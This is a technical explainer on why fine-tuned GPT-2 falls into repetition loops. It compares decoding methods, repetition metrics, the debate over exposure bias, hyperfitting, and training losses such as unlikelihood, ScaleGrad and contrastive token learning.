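# Repetition loops in fine-tuned GPT-2 and the training objectives that reduce them

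## How GPT-2 generates text and how repetition is counted

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. It generates text by adding a word, estimating again, and repeating the process. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. When it always adds the most probable word, it often gets stuck in a repetition loop, a well-known fault in which it keeps repeating the same word, phrase or sentence.

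OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications*, lists "repetitive text" as a failure mode. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) give an example in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They prompted the second-largest GPT-2 with an opening about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The continuation credited the discovery to researchers at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name for the rest of the sample.

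One way to address repetition is to change the rule that picks words from the model's probabilities. This takes little compute and works with any model, but it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The other way is to change the training that produced them.

### Tokens, logits and the generation loop

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are whole words for common words and fragments for rare ones. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues built its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with byte pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible byte values and repeatedly merges symbols that often appear next to each other into new ones. Because the single bytes stay in the vocabulary, the model can represent any string, including misspellings and other alphabets.

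At each step the network computes one score per vocabulary entry. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words after the opening "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

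Suppose the program picks "all". It appends the word, feeds "So long and thanks for all" back into the network, gets new probabilities, and picks again. "All" is now part of the context, just like the words a human wrote, and influences everything generated after it. GPT-2 can take in at most 1,024 tokens of context, including both the prefix and the generated text.

Once a phrase appears in the text, GPT-2 uses it to predict what comes next. This feedback can contribute to a loop but does not force one. Each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the context, so the network never receives quite the same input twice, at least until the context reaches its 1,024-token limit. The loop continues only if the trained model's probabilities favour the repeat each time.

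### Likelihood training, fine-tuning and perplexity

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages, 40 GB of text, with a single objective. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the likelihood loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

and training adjusts the network's parameters so that $L$ falls. In the toy example, if the actual next word is "all", the loss at that position is −log 0.44, or 0.82. Were the model to give "all" a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11. (Logarithms here are natural ones.)

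Work on loops often refers to two properties of this formula. First, the loss at a position depends only on the probability of the actual next token, so it makes no difference whether most of the remaining 0.56 goes to "the" or thousands of words share it. Second, the context $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ is always the real text, even where the model's most probable token was wrong. Jurafsky and Martin introduce this practice under its usual name, teacher forcing. So the model never has to continue its own output in likelihood training, whereas in generation it does so at almost every step after the prefix.

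Fine-tuning means training a model further, after this general training, on a smaller and narrower body of text. OpenAI gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, which lets users ask it for a review with a given star rating. Researchers studying repetition usually fine-tune on Wikipedia, and they compare a changed objective against a baseline model fine-tuned with the likelihood loss alone.

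Perplexity is the same loss in a more readable form. One averages it over the tokens and exponentiates:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{L}{T}\right)$$

A model that gives the actual tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has an average loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as a model that hesitates evenly between four tokens each time. Lower is better. Before any fine-tuning, the four sizes of GPT-2 reached these values on the Wikipedia collection WikiText-103:

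| GPT-2 size | Parameters (millions) | Layers | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 117 | 12 | 37.50 |
| Medium | 345 | 24 | 26.37 |
| Large | 762 | 36 | 22.05 |
| XL | 1,542 | 48 | 17.48 |

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network. Later papers often list the same three smaller models at 124, 355 and 774 million parameters. The best earlier result on this collection was 18.3, so the XL model beat systems built for such benchmarks even though it had not trained on the collection. Radford and colleagues had removed all Wikipedia pages from the training data to avoid overlap with tests like this one.

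Perplexities from different papers need some care, because the unit varies. Radford and colleagues divide the total loss by the number of words. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, divide by the number of GPT-2 tokens, and report 20.75 for the same medium model on the same collection. Part of that gap is just the unit: a text has more tokens than words, so the loss per token is smaller. (They also used the validation articles, and prepared the text differently.)

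Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text that humans wrote. The calculation includes no generated text, so it doesn't show whether the model's own output loops. The formula can be applied to generated text too, but then a lower score is no longer better. Holtzman and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Large and got 1.50 for text generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, against 12.38 for human text, because the model assigns much higher probability to its own loops than to human writing.

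### How a program picks the next token

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the toy example, it takes "all" on every run.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and retains those with the highest total probability. Greedy decoding is beam search with a beam of one. Suppose one word has probability 0.6 and its best successor has 0.3, while another word has probability 0.4 and its best successor has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first word and ends with a pair whose probability is 0.18. A beam of two keeps both words and finds the pair with probability 0.36. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) notes that seeking the most probable sequence makes sense for translation and question answering, where the input determines the output. It makes less sense for an open-ended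 story like the unicorn sample above, which was generated with a beam of 32.

Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time and "that" 8%. Plain sampling has trouble with the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together likely enough to come up often. One odd word then becomes context for the next. There are three common ways to hold the tail down:

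- Temperature divides the logits by a number τ before the softmax. With τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and with τ = 0.1 to 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2 only "all" (0.57) and "the" (0.43) remain.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 that set is "all", "the" and "your", which together have 0.92.

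Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling because no single k suits every position. A small k makes the text bland where hundreds of words would fit, and a large k allows nonsense where only one or two would. The size of the nucleus changes with the distribution, typically between one token and a thousand. With a low p, nucleus sampling is the same as greedy decoding for much of a text, because the nucleus often contains only one token. In the toy example, p = 0.3 leaves only "all".

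There is also a blunter tool, n-gram blocking, which forbids the program to produce any sequence of n tokens that it has already produced.

Jurafsky and Martin write that nobody uses greedy decoding with large language models in practice, because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Most experiments on training objectives still rely on it. Greedy decoding adds no randomness that could break a loop by chance, so it shows the model's top choices directly. This makes it useful for testing whether new training has repaired the probabilities.

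### Rep-n and the other measures

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. The standard measure of repetition in a generated text is the share of its n-grams that are duplicates:

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of unique } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams}}$$

Researchers compute rep-n for each continuation and then average the scores. Most report rep-4, which Welleck and colleagues write as seq-rep-4. Later work largely copied their evaluation.

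A continuation of 100 tokens contains 97 four-grams, since one can begin at each of the first 97 tokens. If the continuation repeats a cycle of 10 different tokens from the start, only 10 four-grams are unique, so rep-4 is 1 − 10/97, or about 0.90. If it repeats a single token throughout, only one four-gram is unique and rep-4 is 0.99. Rep-4 also depends on how early the loop begins. If the first 50 tokens contain no repetition and the 10-token cycle begins at token 51, there are 60 unique four-grams and rep-4 drops to 0.38, although a reader would call this text just as stuck.

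Loops with small variations also score lower. In one of Welleck and colleagues' samples, from a model other than GPT-2, a basketball player "was named" to one team after another, each time on a new date in early 2012. The sample's rep-4 is only 0.277 because the changing dates keep creating new four-grams.

Next-token repetition, which is easy to confuse with rep-n, is measured on human text rather than on text the model generates. The model predicts the next token at every position, and the measure is the share of positions where its top prediction already appears among the preceding tokens, usually the last 128. A stricter version counts only the repeats that are also wrong, meaning the human text has a different token there. The measure can detect a tendency to reuse words before any loop has formed.

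Unique-token counts help detect dull text, because a model that keeps to common words scores low. One version counts the distinct tokens across all generated continuations. The other counts the distinct tokens the model ranks most likely as it predicts each next token in a set of human text. Both counts grow with the amount of text, so they should be compared only with counts from the same test.

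*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares a set of generated texts with a set of human texts. It measures two kinds of error. A model can produce text that humans would hardly ever write, including loops, or it can fail to produce the variety found in human writing. MAUVE uses GPT-2 Large to turn each text into a vector, then groups the vectors into clusters, 500 by default. The share of human texts that falls in each cluster gives a distribution P, and the share of generated texts gives Q.

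The usual gauge of the distance between two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P|Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

but it becomes infinite as soon as one cluster holds human texts and no generated ones. So they compare P and Q each with a mixture of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$. Every value of λ between 0 and 1 yields a point with the coordinates $\exp(-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q|R_\lambda))$ and $\exp(-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P|R_\lambda))$, where c is a scaling constant that they set to 5. The points form a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. If P and Q are identical, both divergences are zero and the area is 1. If they share no cluster at all, the area works out to 1/252, about 0.004.

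For GPT-2 on web text, greedy decoding got a MAUVE score of 0.016, barely above the score for no overlap, while plain sampling got 0.882 and nucleus sampling 0.940. Pillutla and colleagues also asked crowdworkers which of two continuations seemed more human-like. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, the MAUVE ranking agreed closely with the crowdworkers' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.95). All eight used sampling, so this result is less informative about greedy text. The score also depends on c and the clustering, so comparing scores between papers is risky.

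### The usual test, and the human rate

*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), a paper on recurrent networks, introduced *WikiText-103* as a better benchmark than the small, lower-cased news corpus then in use. The dataset contains only articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated Good or Featured: 28,475 for training, with 103 million tokens, and 60 each for validation and testing. "Token" here means a word or punctuation mark, not a GPT-2 token. The articles are whole and in order, so they can be used to train and test a model's ability to keep a long text coherent.

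Welleck and colleagues established the usual way of using it. They cut the test articles into prefixes of 50 tokens, have the model continue each one for 100 tokens, and average the measures over all the continuations, of which there are somewhat under 5,000, judging by the size of the test set. In their GPT-2 experiment, they measured both lengths in GPT-2's own tokens but counted rep-4 on words. Because 100 tokens is only around a tenth of GPT-2's context length, these results miss loops that would have started later, such as at token 150.

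Human text also repeats. Welleck and colleagues found a rep-4 of 0.005 to 0.006 on the real continuations of the same articles, or roughly one duplicate four-gram in every two continuations. An encyclopedia article can hardly avoid repeating a title or full name. Single words repeat far more often, with 49% of the words in the articles also appearing among the 128 words before them. The human figure for next-token repetition is 41% when counted in GPT-2's tokens, so the target for a model depends on whether words or tokens are counted.

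Training objectives should therefore aim for the human rate of repetition, not zero. Blocking repeated four-grams gives a rep-4 of exactly zero for any model, but it also removes the repeats a writer needs. Plain sampling can also push repetition slightly below the human rate. Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. This was true of 73.66% of greedy passages from GPT-2 Large, 0.28% of human passages, and 0.22% of passages from plain sampling, though much of the sampled text was gibberish.

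## GPT-2 fine-tuned by likelihood alone

Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia with the likelihood loss makes it much better at predicting Wikipedia articles, but its greedy continuations loop almost as much as before. Researchers disagree about why. Some blame the loss, some blame decoding for the most probable text, and some point out that the model is never trained on its own output.

### Word, phrase and structural loops

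Welleck and colleagues sort loops by what repeats. The simplest kind repeats a single word. They gave GPT-2 an opening about a song with excerpts in several languages. With greedy decoding, the model continued with German, Italian and Portuguese, then repeated "Portuguese" to the end of the continuation.

A phrase loop repeats several words. In one example, from a smaller model trained only on WikiText-103, a pilot announces "We're going to crash", and the model repeats that sentence until it reaches its token limit.

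A structural loop repeats the same frame but changes a detail each time. Given an opening about the pereiopods (walking legs) of a crustacean, GPT-2 wrote that the first pair "is armed with a large, asymmetrical, and long-range laser cannon". It then gave the second and third pairs the same weapon and had started on the fourth when the continuation ended. Structural loops are harder to define than the other two kinds because a real article on crustaceans might well describe the legs pair by pair in similar sentences.

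Sampling from only the most probable tokens doesn't always stop GPT-2 from repeating itself. When Welleck and colleagues sampled from the three most probable tokens, the model moved past the list of languages, but with nucleus sampling at p = 0.3 it alternated between Spanish and Portuguese.

### The two baselines

Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on WikiText-103 with the likelihood loss and kept the version with the lowest perplexity on the validation articles. These are its results on the same articles:

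| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 20.75 | 15.82 | – |
| Next tokens predicted correctly | 43.0% | 46.4% | – |
| rep-4, greedy decoding | 0.506 | 0.460 | 0.005 |
| Next-token repetition | 58.9% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Distinct tokens among top predictions | 13,300 | 11,800 | 17,700 |

Perplexity fell by about a quarter, but rep-4 fell by less than a tenth and remained about ninety times the human rate. Next-token repetition rose slightly, but the share of wrong repeats stayed at about 31%, so the additional repeats were ones that the human writers had also made. The vocabulary of top predictions shrank, which is a worse sign because it moved further from the human count.

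Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, provide a second baseline. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on WikiText-103 for up to 50,000 steps and tried several ways of decoding from the same trained model, with prefixes and continuations of the usual length:

| Decoding | rep-1 | rep-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.710 | 0.509 |
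| Beam search | 0.770 | 0.617 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 50 | 0.348 | 0.017 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 0.384 | 0.028 |
| Top-k combined with beam search | 0.735 | 0.549 |
| Nucleus combined with beam search | 0.743 | 0.566 |
| Greedy, no 3-gram allowed twice | 0.501 | 0 |
| Human text | 0.299 | 0.011 |

Sampling brings rep-4 close to the human rate, but adding beam search reverses nearly all of that improvement. Banning repeated 3-grams still leaves half the single tokens as duplicates, compared with 30% in human text. The model still reuses the same words in a slightly different order.

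In both baselines, a likelihood-tuned GPT-2 with greedy decoding has a rep-4 of around one half. Finer comparisons are unsafe because the models differ in size. The two groups also probably counted repetition differently, since Jiang and colleagues' figure for human text is twice that of Welleck and colleagues.

### The case against the likelihood loss

Welleck and colleagues argue that the likelihood loss is itself a primary cause of repetition. Their first argument is that greedy decoding depends on which token ranks first, but the loss doesn't. Suppose the correct next word has a probability of 0.4. The loss is 0.92 whether a word already used has a probability of 0.45 or no other word has more than 0.05. Greedy decoding repeats the used word in the first case and picks the correct word in the second.

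The correct token is guaranteed to rank first only when its probability is above one half, which means a loss below 0.69. The fine-tuned GPT-2 medium has an average loss of 2.76 (the natural logarithm of its perplexity of 15.82), so a wrong token can easily rank first.

Each step of likelihood training does lower the logit of every wrong token in proportion to its probability, so a wrong repeat with probability 0.45 is pushed down much more than a wrong word with probability 0.001. The loss is also lowest when the model's probabilities match the real ones, and nothing in the formula favours repetition. The ranking argument therefore shows that likelihood training doesn't treat the top-ranked token differently from the others, but it doesn't explain why that token is so often a repeat.

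Their second argument starts from teacher forcing, which trains the model to predict each token from the human-written text before it. During generation the model predicts from its own output instead, a mismatch called exposure bias. A small mistake then produces a context slightly unlike anything in the training data, which may lead to a larger mistake. Human articles rarely contain the same sentence four times in a row, so training rarely corrects what the model predicts after the fourth.

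The main evidence that likelihood training causes the repetition is that a different loss reduces it. When Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium with an added penalty on repeats in its own continuations (sequence-level unlikelihood), rep-4 fell to 0.042. This is a large effect, but it doesn't establish the cause, because a penalty on repeats might reduce them whatever produced them. Welleck and colleagues allow that the network's architecture or the nature of human language may contribute.

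### The case against choosing the most probable text

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the loops to decoding. The model assigns its own loops a far higher probability than human text, so the loops don't seem to arise because beam search misses text with an even higher probability. People rarely write long runs of highly predictable words. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a property of language itself, since speakers avoid stating the obvious.

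If so, even a perfect model would produce odd text under greedy decoding. For example, a perfect model of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives heads a probability of 0.6 on every toss. Greedy decoding would therefore predict heads forever, which real tosses rarely resemble. Sampling from the same model gives realistic sequences.

The sampler results in Jiang and colleagues' table fit this account, since every row uses the same trained model. The return of loops as sampling gets closer to greedy decoding fits it too. For GPT-2 Large, Holtzman and colleagues found that 0.78% of passages ended in a loop with top-k sampling at k = 40, and 8.86% did when they also lowered the temperature to 0.7.

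Findings differ on whether beam search loops less than greedy decoding. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, a beam width of 16 left 29% of passages stuck in a loop, far fewer than greedy decoding did, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured more repetition with beam search. Passage length probably explains much of the difference. Holtzman and colleagues let the model end a passage early, and wider beams produced shorter passages, which have less room to fall into a loop.

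The coin analogy also understates GPT-2's tendency to repeat, because coin tosses are independent, while GPT-2 raises the probability of a phrase each time the phrase recurs. Holtzman and colleagues observed this themselves, and they doubted that larger models trained with the same word-by-word loss would solve the problem. They and Welleck and colleagues both accept that likelihood training followed by maximising decoding produces loops, but they differ on whether to change the training or the decoding. Welleck and colleagues have a practical reason for changing the training, because tasks such as translation usually rely on beam search, so a fix that works only with sampling is less useful there.

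### Does the model's own text lead it astray?

If exposure bias were serious, a model should continue human text better than its own. He, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019, published in 2021 as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*), using a transformer they trained by likelihood on half of WikiText-103. They prompted it with real text, its own text, real text with the words shuffled, or random words. Its continuations of real text and of its own text looked equally good. It returned to fairly good prose after shuffled words, and its output had some basic structure even after random words. They call this self-recovery.

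They also measured exposure bias by scoring the continuations on their overlap with human text, then dividing the score after real prefixes by the score after model-written ones. Exposure bias should give a ratio above 1 that grows as the prefix gets longer. For prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. When shuffled text replaced the model-written prefixes, the ratio rose from 1.059 to 1.102 as the prefixes got longer, so the measure can detect the effect of damaged prefixes.

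This is good evidence against the idea that any mistake leads to worse ones. It has less bearing on loops, because He and colleagues used plain sampling, which rarely produces them. A shuffled sentence is also a very different context from a sentence repeated four times, so a model could recover from shuffled text and still be unable to stop repeating a sentence.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, replied with an experiment on GPT-2 small that included greedy decoding. They borrowed a bound from imitation learning, which studies programs that learn by copying an expert. If the model's average error per token is ε on human contexts, its total error R over T tokens of its own text satisfies

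$$T\epsilon \le R \le T^2\epsilon$$

The lower end applies if errors don't build up, and the upper end if each error makes the next one worse. They used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-103 in place of the expert, and defined error as the average log of the ratio of the expert's probability to the model's.

Over continuations of up to 512 tokens, total error grew faster than the length of the text. Greedy decoding gave 61% more error than Tε, the total expected if error grew in proportion to length, and had a rep-4 (the share of four-token sequences that are repeats) of 0.90. Plain sampling gave 39% more error than Tε and had a rep-4 of 0.19. Arora and colleagues conclude that accumulated error causes poor text, including repetition.

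There are reasons to be cautious about this result. An excess of 61% is near the bottom of the permitted range; at the top, total error would be hundreds of times Tε. Beam search had more excess error (70%) than greedy decoding but less repetition (0.81). The substitute expert is a likelihood-tuned GPT-2, the kind of model that loops in both baselines above. The comparison also varies only the decoding method, so the result could also support Holtzman and colleagues' view.

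The finding on perplexity seems more solid. Perplexity correlated almost perfectly with the error per token on human text (0.9997) but only loosely with the accumulated error (0.40). This fits the result for GPT-2 medium, which kept falling into repetition loops even as its perplexity improved.

Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, looked at what GPT-2 writes before a loop begins. In one greedy continuation, GPT-2 called a game "a bit of a hit" and then kept adding "that was a bit of a hit" to the same sentence. In their poster, *Does exposure bias really matter?*, they report that people correctly judged whether passages were real or artificial 78% of the time, and conclude that the text leading up to the loop is already unnatural. Exposure bias predicts mistakes before the loop, but such mistakes don't prove it, since greedy text may read unnaturally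 whether or not a loop follows.

### Hyperfitting

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, fine-tuned language models with the ordinary likelihood loss on only 2,000 passages of 256 tokens for 20 passes, until the training loss was nearly zero. Standard advice is to stop long before that, because a model starts to memorise its training data and gets worse on everything else. The models' perplexity on other text did get worse, but the text they generated with greedy decoding became much less repetitive.

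For Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, they reported the following on 300 passages of fiction, news and Wikipedia:

| | Original, greedy | Original, nucleus sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers rated it at least as good as the human text | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Distinct tokens among the last 96 | 34.5% | 57.0% | 62.6% |

In the human continuations, 73.8% of tokens were distinct. The model's perplexity on these texts rose from 13.1 to 103. The 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama rose from 4.9% to 34.3% in the readers' ratings, level with the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

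The models copied little from the 2,000 passages. Fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with them, and a filter that blocked such copying lowered the readers' ratings only slightly, from 42.9% to 41.2% for the Llama model.

Carlsson and colleagues base their explanation on the ranking argument. A model can reach a moderate training loss while still ranking some bad tokens first, but to get near zero it must give the correct token almost all the probability. They hypothesize that a model trained this far learns to rank a suitable token first, and that it continues to do so on new text even where its probabilities are badly off.

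In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on TinyLlama and tested whether hyperfitting merely makes the model more confident. They lowered the original model's temperature until its distributions were as concentrated as the hyperfitted model's. The share of repeated two-token sequences barely changed, going from 0.592 to 0.604, whereas it was 0.140 after hyperfitting. Temperature never changes which token ranks first, so this result is expected for greedy decoding.

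Li and colleagues traced where the hyperfitted model's top choices had ranked in the original model. About 61% had also ranked first, 26% had ranked between second and tenth, and 13% had ranked lower, some below rank 200. When they tried to imitate this reordering by adding a fixed bonus to the 500 most promoted tokens, the bonus acted as damaging noise, so the reordering depends on the context. Training only the last five layers was enough to reproduce the reordering.

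Hyperfitting weakens the claim that the likelihood loss is to blame as such. The formula is the same, the contexts are still human text, and the model still never trains on its own output, yet most of the repetition goes. Exposure bias can't be a sufficient explanation either, then. The ranking argument comes out stronger, in a narrower form: likelihood training as people normally do it stops at a loss where the top rank is unreliable. The result also counts against a purely decoding-based account, since greedy decoding from the hyperfitted Llama beat nucleus sampling from the original with readers of the longer texts. (On shorter ones the two were level.)

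Both studies tested the recipe only on models newer than GPT-2. Using it to stop loops also has a serious drawback for anyone who needs the model's probabilities for something else, because a perplexity of 103 makes them nearly useless as estimates.

### What decoding fixes do, and what they cost

Greedy decoding cannot leave a loop if the repeated token ranks first at every step. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) points out that greedy decoding follows a single text and never tries an alternative, so the loop continues until the output reaches its length limit.

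A model can escape a repetition loop under plain sampling, but the usual methods of excluding low-probability tokens can make escape impossible. Chen and Wang (2026) worked out when this happens in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* Suppose a loop is ten tokens long and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.92. With plain sampling, the chance of completing another round is 0.92 to the tenth power, or 43%, so the loop soon ends. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, each loop token exceeds the threshold by itself and is the only token that can be sampled, so the chance of another round is 100% and the loop never ends.

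In one test, eleven recent models were given contexts that repeated a sentence or other short passage up to 200 times. With p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked by the end, depending on the model, meaning that the model had no chance of escaping the repetition. With plain sampling none were locked, though the chance of escape may be too small to help much in practice. At a temperature of 0.6 without trimming, one model still looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 attempts at structured output such as tables and lists, compared with 59 under its recommended settings.

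Penalties work on the logits before the program picks a token. Three are common:

- A repetition penalty divides the logit of every token already in the text by a constant, or multiplies it if the logit is negative.
- A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of each of those tokens.
- A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for every time the token has appeared.

All three also hit tokens that a text has to reuse, such as line breaks and names. A sampler called DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is more selective. It compares the end of the text with everything before it. If the last n tokens have occurred earlier, DRY lowers the logit of the token v that followed them on that occasion:

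$$u_v' = u_v - \lambda\,\beta^{\,n-L}$$

With the default settings λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2, a match of three tokens subtracts 1.4 from the logit of the token that would extend it, which divides that token's odds by about four. A match of five subtracts 4.3 and divides the odds by about seventy. At ten the penalty is 70, and the token has practically no chance of being chosen. Matches stop at "sequence breakers" such as line breaks, colons and quotation marks, so that DRY does not penalize the formatting of lists and dialogues.

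Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, compared these methods on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They counted how often a new token extended a repeat of at least four tokens:

| Method | Steps that extend a repeat |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| n-gram blocking | 4.3% |

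A control that disturbed the logits as often as DRY does, but without looking for matches, hardly changed the rate (12.1%), so DRY's effect comes from the matching. N-gram blocking has the best result in the table but does the most harm on other tasks. It lowered the scores of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by more than ten percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DRY left those scores unchanged.

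Chen and Wang disagree on that last point. They found that DRY lowers accuracy on GSM8K and on a harder mathematics test by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because a derivation has to copy the same expressions from line to line. They tested smaller models, which may account for some of the difference. Weidmann invented DRY, and Chen and Wang propose a modification of it, so both sides have an interest in the result. It would be rash to assume that DRY does not reduce accuracy, at least in mathematics.

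They also found that DRY's penalty stays small in text full of sequence breakers, such as data records or short lines of dialogue, because a match can't cross a breaker. Under DRY, 61% of locked passages stayed locked when a breaker came after every six tokens, compared with 0.2% when one came after every eight. Their remedy penalises a token according to how many times it has followed the same 24 tokens, breakers included. Adding this penalty to DRY cut the number of loops in 1,800 structured outputs from 167 to 34, none of which ran to the length limit. Using it instead of DRY's own penalty left 92 loops, one of which reached the limit, and restored normal accuracy in mathematics.

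Neither version works well when a user wants repetition. When Chen and Wang asked models to repeat a text word for word, the models complied more than 90% of the time without a penalty and about 10% of the time with DRY, with or without the new term. On a stricter copying test with 160 attempts per model, two models succeeded 126 and 120 times without a penalty, 29 and 17 times with DRY, and 76 and 62 times with the new term alone.

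## Three losses that penalise words already used

Likelihood training lowers a wrong token's score by an amount that depends on its probability, whether or not the token has already appeared in the text. Three research groups changed the loss to account for which tokens the context contains, and left the rest of training the same. The model still generates no text during training, so these losses need little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning.

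### Token-level unlikelihood

Welleck and colleagues proposed the first of these losses. At each position they list the negative candidates, which are all the tokens so far except the correct next one:

$$C_t = \{x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\} \setminus \{x_t\}$$

If "So long and thanks for" continues with "all", the negative candidates are the five words of the opening. If the writer had repeated "long" instead, "long" would come off the list, so the loss never penalises a repeat at the very place where a human made it. Writing $p(\cdot)$ for the model's probabilities given the context, the loss at position t is

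$$L_t = -\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

The first term is the likelihood loss. The second is almost zero for an improbable candidate (0.01 at a probability of 0.01) and grows with the candidate's probability (0.92 at 0.6). The weight α is usually 1. Common words such as "the" are candidates at nearly every position, which Welleck and colleagues consider an advantage because likelihood-trained models overuse such words.

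Welleck and colleagues tested the token-level unlikelihood loss on a 16-layer transformer trained from scratch on WikiText-103. With greedy decoding, rep-4 fell from 0.442 to 0.283, still far above the human 0.006, and perplexity rose from 25.6 to 26.9. Crowdworkers preferred its text to the baseline's in 17 of 30 comparisons, too close to even to show a clear preference. A sequence-level version, which penalises repeats in the model's own output, produced much larger gains and was the only version they used on GPT-2.

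### ScaleGrad

Lin, Han and Joty (2021), in *Straight to the Gradient*, proposed a loss called ScaleGrad. It divides the vocabulary into tokens that have already appeared and novel ones. During training, it multiplies the probability of every novel token by a constant γ between 0 and 1, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$\tilde p_i = \begin{cases} \gamma\, p_i / Z & \text{if token } i \text{ is novel} \\ p_i / Z & \text{if it has appeared} \end{cases} \qquad Z = \gamma \sum_{\text{novel}} p_j + \sum_{\text{used}} p_j$$

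The loss is $-\log \tilde p(x_t)$, where $\tilde p$ lowers the probability of novel tokens. To predict a novel token well during training, the model therefore has to give it a higher raw probability. Generation uses the raw probabilities, so novel tokens become more likely.

Multiplying a probability by γ has the same effect as adding log γ to the logit. So a model that minimised the ScaleGrad loss perfectly would match a perfect likelihood-trained model decoded with a presence penalty of −log γ. For γ = 0.2, the main setting in the GPT-2 experiments, the penalty is 1.61, which divides the odds of a used token against a novel one by five.

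ScaleGrad's set of used tokens is the same as unlikelihood's set of negative candidates, except that it includes the correct next token if that token is a repeat. So when a human writer repeats a word, ScaleGrad pushes the model towards that word slightly less strongly than likelihood training does.

### Contrastive token learning

Jiang and colleagues compare the correct token directly with the recent ones. With $u$ for the logits, their contrastive term is

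$$L_t^{\text{CT}} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{c \in N_t} e^{\,u_c - u_{x_t}}\Bigr)$$

where the negative candidates $N_t$ are the last M tokens before position t, again without the correct one. For GPT-2 they set M to 60. They also keep duplicates, so a word that occurs three times among those 60 tokens counts three times. The full loss is the likelihood loss plus this term.

The term gets close to zero only if the correct token's logit is well above that of every negative candidate. If $N_t$ contained the whole vocabulary except the correct token, the formula would be the likelihood loss itself. In effect, contrastive token learning adds a second likelihood loss at each position, with a vocabulary of only the correct token and the recent ones.

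### One position under each loss

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the correct next token, 0.6 to a token that has already appeared, and 0.2 to all other tokens combined. The correct token and these other tokens have not appeared yet. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to the loss's gradient. The table lists these pushes for each loss, with positive numbers for upward ones. The last column shows the combined probability of the other tokens, initially 20%, after one tenth of each push is added to its logit, assuming that thousands of tokens share that probability.

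| Loss | Correct token | Repeated token | All others | Others after a small step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +0.80 | −0.60 | −0.20 | 20.4% |
| Likelihood and unlikelihood, α = 1 | +1.10 | −1.20 | +0.10 | 20.9% |
| ScaleGrad, γ = 0.2 | +0.94 | −0.88 | −0.06 | 20.6% |
| Contrastive term alone | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 20.6% |
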